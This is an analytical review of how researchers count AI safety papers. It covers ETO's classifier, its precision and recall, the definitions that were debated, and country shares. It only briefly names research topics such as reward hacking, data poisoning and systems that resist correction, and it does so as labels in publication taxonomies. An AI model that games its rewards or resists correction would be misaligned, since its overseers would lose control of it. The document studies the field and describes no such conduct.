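# How much of AI research is about safety: the evidence from publications

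## What does it mean to measure safety's share of AI research?

AI safety research is the part of artificial intelligence research meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. Much of the rest is capabilities research, meant to make AI systems more capable or more efficient. Over the past decade, several groups have tried to measure safety's share by counting papers. Their method comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which scholars have long used to track the growth of fields and the output of institutions.

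These groups want to measure the safety share, which is the number of papers they class as safety research divided by the number of all papers in the set they examine, called the corpus. If a corpus holds 1,000 papers and 50 of them are about safety, the safety share is 5%. The result depends on which papers researchers class as safety and which they include in the corpus. Classing work on biased hiring software as safety raises the share, while including every hospital study that used a neural network lowers it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, while counts at leading conferences have climbed from under 1% to well above 2%. These findings can both be correct because studies can differ in what they class as safety and what they include in the corpus.

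### Why people want the number

People mostly use safety's share of AI research as a sign of the field's priorities. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety as evidence that far more effort goes into making AI powerful than into making it safe. They also asked companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which is a share of spending rather than of publications. Journalists have read the publication share the same way. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* treated ETO's figure of 2% as raising a question about public and private priorities.

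*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that few AI researchers work on safety, citing as evidence that roughly 2 percent of papers at top machine-learning venues are safety-relevant. That inference works only if safety researchers and other AI researchers write papers at about the same rate. A share of papers also differs from a share of staff, money or computing power. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, for example, concerned computing power. As Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company promised superintelligence alignment 20 percent of the computing power it had secured.

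The other use is as a rough outside indicator of what companies do. Outsiders cannot inspect the budgets or staff lists of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, but they can read what those companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the companies' research output to check a ranking that its author's acquaintances took for granted, with Anthropic first and Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it. It describes the result as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the quantity of interest is doubtful.

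### Which papers to examine

The widest corpus is everything in the large publication indexes. ETO draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines five databases and covers more than 280 million articles in all subjects, according to ETO's *Documentation* for that corpus. One program identifies the AI papers and another identifies the safety papers among them, so both the numerator and the denominator are estimates. The AI papers can come from any discipline, so a study of tumour detection in a medical journal may well be counted in the denominator. ETO's published figures cover only articles with a title or abstract in English.

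A much smaller corpus is the list of papers accepted at a few conferences. In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences. Referees review each submission, and a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the leading conferences, is a major publication. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which presents the results of the AI Safety Research Tracker project, covers the 55,794 papers accepted at those three from 2019 onwards. The denominator is easy to count with this corpus, but workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts are left out. According to the project's own write-up, a large part of safety work appears in those forms.

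The corpus can also be one company's output, in which case the safety share describes that company's published research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only 80 safety papers across all the companies it covered, and with so few papers, a handful of borderline decisions can visibly change a company's result. None of the three kinds of corpus includes research that a company does not publish.

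### What counts as safety

AI safety research has no authoritative definition. ETO wrote a deliberately broad one, under which a paper counts if its main subject is how to get AI systems to do their intended job in real-world use with "minimal adverse side effects". It covers robustness (keeping a system working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, unwanted bias, the testing of any AI system, and the alignment of AI with human values.

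Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, define safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment (when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They sort all other research into three classes: AI ethics (harms such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions), reliability and explainability for ordinary models, and general machine learning. They criticize the narrow definition for excluding racial harm, but use it because frontier developers' own safety policies are based on it.

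The two definitions sort typical papers like this:

| A paper about... | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting an image classifier from hostile inputs | Safety | Reliability |
| Removing gender bias from a hiring model | Safety | Ethics |
| How a language model represents facts internally | Safety | Safety |
| Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests | Safety | Safety |
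| Policy for highly capable AI | Usually not safety | Safety |
| A cheaper way to train models | Not safety | General machine learning |

The narrow set is far smaller than the broad one but is not entirely contained in it, as the policy row shows. ETO's definition excludes research agendas and most public-policy research, whereas Silva and Oduro have a safety subcategory for policy and governance.

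### Who or what does the labelling

Nobody can read tens of thousands of papers, and the oldest shortcut is to search them for keywords. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) published their keyword list in *AI safety*. For adversarial robustness, they searched publication databases for "adversarial examples". For reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in how people score it), they searched for that phrase or several synonyms together with "AI". They adjusted the searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Anyone can repeat such a search, but it can return irrelevant papers because words have more than one meaning. Silva and Oduro give the example of "alignment", which in computer vision can refer to lining up two images. A keyword search also misses safety papers that use other words.

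Citation clusters avoid that second problem. Papers on one topic tend to cite each other, so a program can group them by their citations without looking at the vocabulary. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, began with keywords and listed 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles from each cluster, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster where under 40% of papers looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. The method found work that the keywords alone would have missed, but it also included irrelevant papers in the selected clusters and left out safety papers in clusters on other subjects.

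A third method is to train a classifier, a program that labels papers as safety research or not, on examples that people have labelled. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword patterns, used them to put provisional labels on a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on those labels. The model can run over millions of articles, but uncertainty in the human labels carries over to its results. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time.

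The newest studies give a language model each paper's title and abstract, along with written definitions, and ask it to choose a class. The model can use context to identify which sense of "alignment" a paper uses, and researchers can change a definition by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of papers. Some studies combine this method with keyword searches. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for safety and ethics keywords, which left about 11,800, and then used a language model to remove nearly half of those.

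### How good are the labels?

In an invented example, a careful expert reads all 1,000 papers in a corpus and finds 50 safety papers. A classifier labels 60 papers as safety, including 40 of the expert's 50.

| | Expert: safety | Expert: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safety | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Classifier: not safety | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that really are safety papers: 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the fraction of the real safety papers that the classifier finds: 40 out of 50, or 80%. The true safety share is 5% and the classifier's is 6%. In general

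measured share = true share × recall ÷ precision

and here 5% × 0.80 ÷ 0.67 gives the 6%. A classifier can therefore make plenty of mistakes and still land on the right share, provided that its false alarms and its misses are equal in number. ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for its safety classifier, which would inflate the share by about a tenth, so that a true 2% would come out as 2.2%.

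That correction works only if the test papers resemble the corpus. Suppose the same classifier is applied to a different 1,000 papers, of which only 10 are about safety. It finds 8 of them but still raises about 21 false alarms among the other 990, so its precision falls to 28% and the measured share is 2.9% when the true share is 1%. False alarms matter more when safety papers are rarer. ETO took some of its test articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops, so safety papers were probably more common there than in AI research as a whole.

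Researchers can choose how to balance precision against recall. Silva and Oduro told their language model to keep any doubtful paper at a first screening, which favours recall, and then used a second, stricter reading to remove papers in which safety was a side issue. Safety's share of their corpus was 4.6% after the first screening and 3.1% after the second.

Precision and recall take the expert's word as the truth. Cohen's kappa treats two labellers as equals and measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, expert and classifier agree on 40 + 930 = 970 papers, or 97%. That sounds superb, but most papers are plainly not about safety and two careless labellers would agree on most of them too. If each had handed out labels at random at their actual rates, both would say "safety" for 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of papers and both "not safety" for 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, which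 makes 89.6% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement above luck as a fraction of the most there could be:

(0.970 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.71

On the usual scale, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement and anything higher is almost perfect. A labeller who marked all 1,000 papers "not safety" would agree with the expert on 95% of them but have a kappa of zero.

Raw agreement therefore makes labels for a rare topic look more reliable than they are, so readers need to know whether a study reports raw agreement or kappa. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 of their model's decisions and agreed on 111. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the number appears to be raw agreement, and the real kappa must be lower. Kappa can also make labels look less reliable than they are, because it drops sharply when one label dominates. Silva and Oduro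 found a kappa of only 0.46 on one label, although the two models they compared agreed on 85% of papers.

### Which organisation gets the credit

Producing a figure for a company, rather than a whole field, requires a rule for deciding which papers to credit to it, because AI papers often have authors from several institutions. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that publishes these counts, gives the most generous rule. It counts a paper once for every organisation with at least one author on it, so a joint paper from the universities of Texas and Tokyo counts as one full paper for each. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is stricter and credits a company only if the paper is on the company's website or the paper's first author lists the company as an affiliation. The AI Safety Research Tracker tries to identify the organisation that led the work.

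These rules give very different counts. In the tracker's data, Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers if it must be the lead organisation and 107 if any affiliated author is enough. A company's safety share need not change as much, because the broader rule also raises its total number of papers. The share will change if the company's staff join outside projects more often on safety than on other subjects.

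## What did the first counts of safety papers, from the mid-2010s to 2022, find?

The first people to count safety papers mostly wanted to help donors compare organisations or to map a scattered new field for people entering it. Between 2020 and 2022 they produced lists, totals and growth charts, but only one of these studies estimated safety's share of AI research.

### A rise after 2015

The earliest count was a keyword search by Juric and colleagues, who ran 13 queries on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, three large indexes of academic work, and gathered papers dated from 1985 to 2019. The number of papers rose strongly from 2015. Juric and colleagues charted the yearly counts without printing the numbers, so readers cannot work out exactly how fast the field grew.

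A keyword search can exaggerate a rise like this. The search term "adversarial examples", for instance, refers to inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers introduced that idea in papers from 2014 and 2015, so the search would miss older work on similar problems under other names. Some of the growth may therefore come from wider use of the phrase.

Other methods give about the same starting date, though. Toner and Acharya, who grouped papers by their citations, found almost no papers in their robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from around 2015 and a steep climb from around 2017. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 85 selected papers on giving AI systems human values, dates the start of serious publishing to around 2015.

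Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for words much older than the field, such as "safe" and "robust", and also found growth. Their chart shows 10 papers for 2016 and 117 for 2023, even though they ran the search on 1 November 2023 and missed the last two months of that year. The chart's bars add up to 441 papers, but the review covers only 383, so some papers must be counted more than once. Double counting of that size could not produce a tenfold rise.

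### Robustness, interpretability and reward learning

Toner and Acharya, working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched the center's map of citation clusters for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system uses people's behaviour or feedback to work out what they want, instead of pursuing a goal written by a programmer.

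The keywords came from three overviews of the field, leaving out terms that are common elsewhere in machine learning, such as "distributional shift". The robustness list included "safe exploration" and "adversarial example". The interpretability list consisted of any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab", and the reward learning list included phrases such as "human feedback" and "inverse reinforcement learning" (inferring a goal from observed behaviour).

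They dropped most of the 42 clusters that these words turned up. Some were on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records. In another, about robots that move so that people can guess their next action, only about 16% of papers looked relevant. They kept eight:

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated relevance of each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
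| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56–81% |

The relevance estimates have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The study gives two figures for one reward-learning cluster, 81% and 56%, without explaining the difference.

Adversarial examples dominate the count, with 4,406 papers, or 29% of the total, in a single cluster almost entirely on that topic. Toner and Acharya said that the label "safety" fits reward learning less well than any other area. Most papers in that area's largest cluster are about robots that learn by imitating a demonstration. They included this work as a borderline case, and thought much of the research in the area had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

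The three areas also grew differently. Robustness grew fastest, with rapid increases in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020, though the United States stayed clearly ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was far behind. Toner and Acharya suggested that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have helped by raising the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they did not test this. Reward learning had more papers than the other two areas in the early 2010s and grew more slowly afterwards. The EU was second there too, although its output had grown little in recent years, and China rose to third.

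### Choosing papers by motive

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel published a much smaller count, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which selected papers by why they were written. It was a hand-built catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and was intended to help donors judge organisations by their research. The catalogue had about 930 items. About 360 of these were papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with an explicit interest in TAI safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits and university centres. Riedel and Deibel attempted full coverage only for this group.

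Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it addressed other researchers, said something substantive about safety, and was motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI). They left out papers that would probably have been written anyway. They did not require peer review, nor did a paper have to mention transformative AI, since some authors avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. In a discussion under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers explained that "motivation" meant whether a topic stood out as unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not whether the author was altruistic.

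They adopted this rule partly to avoid including every paper on adversarial examples, most of which they thought were written for other reasons. The rule would therefore exclude most of Toner and Acharya's largest cluster. This explains much of the gap between Riedel and Deibel's count of about 360 works and Toner and Acharya's count of more than 15,000, although Riedel and Deibel also covered far fewer organisations and years. The rule's weakness is that the compiler has to guess why each paper was written, and Riedel and Deibel conceded that such judgements are subjective.

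Their list shows what one group of organisations wrote about a particular worry. It was not a sample of AI research, and they warned that measuring research by counting papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks.

### The apparent fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel also found that the number of technical safety papers from their 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Across all organisations in the database, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82. When they included blog posts and other web content, the total rose from 125 to 161, though they had collected web content haphazardly.

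They considered the pandemic, a move towards blog posts and gaps in their data as possible explanations for the drop, but drew no conclusion. Gaps were likely because they published the database on 22 December, before the year was over, and relied on organisations' own lists and existing reviews, both of which lag behind new work. But missing papers should also have reduced the count of policy and forecasting papers, which did not fall.

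Later evidence suggests that gaps in the data explain the apparent fall in papers after 2019. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues started with Riedel and Deibel's collection of papers from arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post preprints. They added papers by hand from other bibliographies and a newsletter, and removed articles that were not about alignment, which left 707 arXiv papers. The number of papers in their collection also fell steeply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers, kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers.

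To check, they trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers apart from 1,679 other papers that those papers cite. The classifier scores a random alignment paper above a random paper from the other group about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept the 4,621 that scored above a cutoff. When these papers were included, the fall disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

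The new count probably corrects the fall, but it is weak evidence of how fast alignment research grew. The classifier accepted more than six times as many papers as the hand-built list contained, and some of these must be mistakes. If it wrongly accepts, say, 5% of unrelated papers, it will add 50 papers to the count in a year with 1,000 unrelated papers and 200 in a year with 4,000. The count would then rise even if the number of alignment papers stayed the same. Checking this would require the yearly size of the whole section, which Kirchner and colleagues did not report.

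### What the papers were about

Kirchner and colleagues collected roughly 6,000 items that they treated as alignment research, of which 707, or about 12%, were arXiv papers. The rest included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, and hundreds of wiki entries, newsletter summaries and transcripts of talks. Output on the forum and arXiv grew from under 20 articles a year to over 400 between 2017 and 2022, but the forum only opened in 2018, so part of that growth came from having a new place to publish.

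They used a program to sort the forum posts and arXiv papers into five groups by the similarity of their text, then named the groups. The largest, with 988 items, was "alignment foundations", which covers work to make the basic concepts of alignment rigorous. One researcher, Stuart Armstrong, had published 154 of those items. The other groups dealt with systems that act in an environment, systems such as language models that turn an input into an output, human values, and governance. Theory and governance tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Counts that omit forum posts, as most later ones do, will therefore overrepresent applied research.

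Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review covers a very different literature. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117, some of them not peer reviewed, by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or had results that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

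Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk they address. A paper could have more than one label, and there were 475 labels in all:

| Risk | Typical problem | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect | 72 |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or design choices | 66 |
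| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that diverge from human preferences | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | Harm while a system learns by trial and error | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | Hostile inputs or poisoned training data | 49 |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions that change after training | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | Systems that alter themselves or resist correction | 20 |

Thirty percent of the papers developed and tested algorithms, and another 22% trained or tested agents in simulation. Only 21 papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's outputs to causes inside it, and only seven tested systems in the real world.

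From this they argued that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing human extinction. Their evidence supports this for refereed papers, but their method favors ordinary engineering work. A search for "robust" will bring in many papers on noisy data. They also left out, as they acknowledged, most preprints and all forum discussion, where researchers publish much of the work on extreme risks. Riedel and Deibel's rule has the opposite effect, because it removes most work with an ordinary engineering motive. Neither collection can show how much of safety research is about catastrophe.

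### Why there was only one estimate of the share

A share needs a count of all AI papers from the same sources, over the same years and under the same rules as the count of safety papers. Most of these works had no such total:

| Work | Safety papers counted | Total needed for a share |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Results of 13 queries on three indexes | All AI papers in those indexes, without duplicates |
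| Riedel and Deibel | About 360 works from 17 organisations | All AI research by the same organisations |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 4,621 papers in arXiv's AI section | All papers in that section |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers, mostly refereed | All AI papers that pass the same filters |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gave general totals, using figures from arXiv's staff for the number of papers in each AI-related category, for most categories from 2015 to 2020. But dividing Riedel and Deibel's list by those totals would not give a meaningful share, because the list includes books and policy reports and leaves out most of the world's universities. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, since they had downloaded the entire section. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began with a query for AI terms alone, which could have provided a rough total, but they did not report how many papers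 it matched. That total would also have been too large, because it would have included the narrow applications they removed from their own set.

Growth in the number of safety papers is weak evidence about priorities without a count of all AI papers. AI research as a whole was also expanding quickly in these years, so the number of safety papers could multiply while their share stayed flat or fell.

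Toner and Acharya avoided the problem because they took both numbers from CSET's map. After counting the papers in the eight safety clusters, they counted those in every cluster where more than half the papers were about AI. They found over 1.9 million papers in nearly 2,000 clusters and concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. Dividing the first count by the second gives 0.8%. Removing the papers in the safety clusters that they estimated to be irrelevant would leave about 12,500 and lower the share to roughly 0.66%.

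Other errors make the figure too low. Up to half the papers in an "AI" cluster could be about something else, which would inflate the total, and many safety papers are in clusters that the search did not select. One such cluster contains *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that turned broad worries about AI into technical research problems. Toner and Acharya described that cluster separately because it mixes safety research with philosophy and futurism. Only about 41% of its 1,268 papers looked relevant, so adding them would barely change the result. Safety papers scattered through the other clusters could matter more, but nobody had counted them.

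The estimate also combines all years, including many before the field existed, so it cannot show whether safety's share was rising. Georgetown researchers later used the trained classifier that produces ETO's figures.

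## What share of all AI research papers is about safety?

The figure usually quoted for safety's share of AI research is 2%. It comes from ETO, which has published three sets of counts since April 2024, each covering six years of papers. ETO put the share at about 2% in the first two. It gave no overall share for the third, which runs to the end of 2024, but its tables imply about 3%.

### Finding the AI papers

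The Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of articles behind these counts, combines three general indexes (The Lens, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) with arXiv and Papers with Code, a site for machine-learning research. The same paper often appears in several of them, so ETO automatically merges records that match on at least two of the following: title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. It also merges records that match on only one of these if the year or the authors' surnames agree. A merged article takes the earliest date among its records, so a 2019 preprint that was published in a journal in 2021 counts towards 2019.

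ETO then trained language models to recognise AI papers, using examples from arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. It ran these models on every article from 2010 onwards that had an English title or abstract. Papers on computer vision, language processing and robotics count as AI.

The total therefore covers a very wide range of research. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 of the AI articles from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10%, were about medicine. The Observatory's company table for the same years lists more AI articles from the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, than from Meta. So the 2% is a share of all research involving AI, most of which has little to do with the companies that build chatbots.

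### What counts as safety

ETO's definition starts from the fact that a system can behave differently in use than it did in the laboratory. Real data may not resemble the training data, and people may feed the system malicious inputs. Much of the definition consists of rulings on borderline topics, and ETO's rulings sort papers like this:

| Counts as safety | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Methods for making a system follow utilitarian values | An argument that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics |
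| Building a specific idea of fairness into a model | A debate about what fairness means |
| Keeping a model reliable when its input data are noisy | Making models more accurate in general |
| Defending an AI system against hostile inputs | Using AI to detect intruders on a computer network |
| Unwanted bias in a deployed system | How widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments |

The definition also includes monitoring and control of AI systems, training of users and developers, and research on systems that cooperate with people. It excludes surveys of AI researchers and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, and annotators had to reject any paper whose subject was unclear.

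These rules suit engineering papers better than the conceptual writing that makes up much of the alignment literature. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* lists topics that stood out in the first release, and they reflect this: data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data). A reader who worries mainly about losing control of very capable systems would probably count only a small part of that list as safety research. ETO tells readers with a more specific idea of safety that its numbers may describe a different body of work.

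### Training the safety classifier

ETO built its safety classifier in five steps:

1. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. Some came from the AI articles in the corpus and others from safety-relevant conferences, workshops and online collections.
2. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the whole set into 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
3. Using the development articles, the team wrote 83 labelling rules and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%. Of these, 69 looked for words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 checked whether its wording placed it in a particular group of similar articles.
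4. Software combined the rules' votes into a provisional label for each training article. About five rules applied to the average development article, and rules contradicted each other on roughly one article in ten.
5. ETO trained a logistic regression on the provisional labels. This is a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues and turns the total into a probability.

ETO reported a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for the classifier, along with an average score across the safety and non-safety classes. These three figures are consistent only if about 31% of the validation articles were about safety, roughly ten times the proportion in the corpus. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of the papers labeled as safety in the corpus than in the validation set. The validation set was also only a random 15% of 2,806 articles, or about 420. About 130 of those would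 be safety papers, so the precision and recall could each be off by about seven percentage points.

The human labels are also less consistent than the 75% raw agreement makes them look. ETO doesn't report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If the share of safety articles among those labelled twice was also 31%, chance alone would produce about 57% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.42, well below the level usually called substantial agreement.

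Some of ETO's rules for labeling safety papers also used publication dates. A recent date is a reasonable clue that a paper is about safety, since the field is young. But if those rules make newer papers more likely to get the label, they account for part of the growth that ETO measured. ETO's documentation does not give the number of rules that used dates or their effect on the results.

### Three releases

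| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2024 | April 2025 | 2026 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (derived) |
| Growth in safety articles, first year to last | 315% | 312% | no global figure |
| AI articles | about 1.2 million | no figure | about 1.84 million (derived) |
| Share as ETO gave it | 2% | about 2% | none |
| Share from the two totals | 2.5% | none | about 3% (derived) |

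The derived figures come from country tables, which give each country's number of articles and its percentage of the world total. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's safety table, the United States has 11,829 articles, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,300. China's 6,772 articles, or 12%, imply about 56,400. The percentages are rounded, but only a total between roughly 55,000 and 57,500 fits all ten countries in the table. The same calculation for all AI articles gives a total between 1.80 and 1.88 million, so safety articles make up between 2.9% and 3.2% of them.

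The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) published totals for two other subjects in the same release, so the method can be tested. For autonomy, meaning self-driving vehicles and similar systems, ETO counts 4,355 articles from China, or 19%. That implies a total of about 22,900, and ETO's own total is roughly 23,000. For large language models, ETO counts 37,377 articles from China, or 29%, and 19,925 from the United States, or 15%. These imply totals of about 129,000 and 133,000, and ETO's own total is a little over 130,000.

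The first release's 2% was also rounded down. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, published a month after the first safety post, reported about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. The first release's 30,000 safety articles were 2.5% of that total. The second release's 45,000 would round to 2% only if there were at least 1.8 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023. That is 50% more than in the previous period, so the second share may have been above 2.5%.

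The apparent rise from 2.5% to 3% may not all be growth. In October 2025, between the second and third releases, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) removed Web of Science from the corpus, which lost about 7% of its publications as a result. ETO reported in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and made little difference to overall counts. New papers also take time to reach the indexes, and ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be seriously incomplete. If safety researchers post more of their work as preprints than other AI researchers do, safety's share for those years will look too high until the journal papers are indexed, because preprints are indexed quickly.

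Safety is a modest subject by ETO's measure, with 56,000 articles. That is more than twice as many as autonomy has, but fewer than half as many as large language models have.

### A steady 2% and a rising yearly share

ETO pools all these shares, dividing its six-year total of safety papers by its six-year total of AI papers. A pooled share can stay the same while the yearly share rises.

The first release has enough numbers to work this out. Between 2017 and 2022, yearly AI output grew 121%, to 2.21 times its starting level. Safety output grew 315%, to 4.15 times its starting level. The change in safety's share of a single year's papers is therefore

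4.15 ÷ 2.21 = 1.88

so the yearly share nearly doubled. Turning this into percentages takes an assumption about the years in between. If both grew at a steady rate, the totals of 1.2 million and 30,000 would break down like this:

| Year | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 130,000 | 2,200 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 152,000 | 2,900 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 178,000 | 3,900 | 2.2% |
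| 2020 | 209,000 | 5,100 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 245,000 | 6,800 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 287,000 | 9,100 | 3.2% |
| All six | 1,200,000 | 30,000 | 2.5% |

The actual yearly counts were a bit different from those in the table. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), a news report on the first release, gives about 1,800 safety papers for 2017 and over 7,000 for 2022. Both are lower than the table's figures, so the counts for the middle years must have been higher. With DailyAI's counts and the table's AI totals, the share still nearly doubles, but from a lower start, rising from about 1.4% to 2.6%.

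In its second release, ETO wrote that safety was still only about 2% of AI research despite its rapid growth. The figure stayed the same because five of the six years in the second window were also in the first, and because rounding to a whole percent can hide a sizeable change. ETO also pointed out that AI research as a whole was growing, but this can't explain a flat share because AI research was growing more slowly than safety research.

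### Countries

Nine countries are in the top ten for both safety articles and AI articles in the third release. Dividing a country's safety articles by its AI articles gives its safety share, and comparing the growth rates of the two counts shows how much its yearly share changed.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Yearly share in 2024 as a multiple of 2019 |
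|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.7 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 2.0 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 5.1 |

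The yearly share rose in all nine countries, so the trend does not depend on one country. A paper counts for every country with an author on it, so a joint American and Chinese paper is in both countries' rows.

The United States published the most safety papers over the six years, but its lead over China was small by 2024. American safety output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while China's grew 365%. If both grew steadily, the United States went from about 1,500 safety papers in 2019 to about 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to about 2,100.

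China's numbers are less certain than the others because the corpus omits many China-based journals, including some that ETO can no longer obtain, and the safety classifier runs only on articles in English. China's safety and AI counts are therefore both too low. The effect on its share depends on how much of the missing work is about safety, which ETO has not measured. The share also varies between Chinese institutions. At Tsinghua University, 588 of 14,290 AI papers are about safety, or 4.1%, which is close to the American figure. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has almost twice as many AI papers, the share is 1.9%.

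Semafor, which had early access to the first release, reported that 5% of 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, against 1% of Chinese ones. ETO's published totals are roughly consistent with this. Americans contributed to 40% of the 30,000 safety articles and 18% of the 1.2 million AI articles, or about 12,000 out of 216,000, which is 5.6%. For China, the figures are 3,600 out of 300,000, or 1.2%. Semafor's percentages should be slightly lower because ETO's totals include 2022, when safety's share was at its highest.

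### Did America's share of safety research fall by half?

The American share of the world's safety papers falls from 40% to 30% to 21% across ETO's three releases. Some of this decline probably reflects real growth elsewhere, above all in China and India, but the latest drop coincides with a change in how ETO assigns papers to countries.

ETO mostly relied on the affiliation data that came with its sources until its October 2025 update, when it switched to its own system for matching authors to organisations. The switch added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO warned users that some counts would go down as a result.

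The American count fell from about 13,500 papers for 2018 to 2023 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 for 2019 to 2024 in the new table. The later window drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have raised the total because American output was growing. The fall of about 1,700 papers must therefore come mainly from changes to the data.

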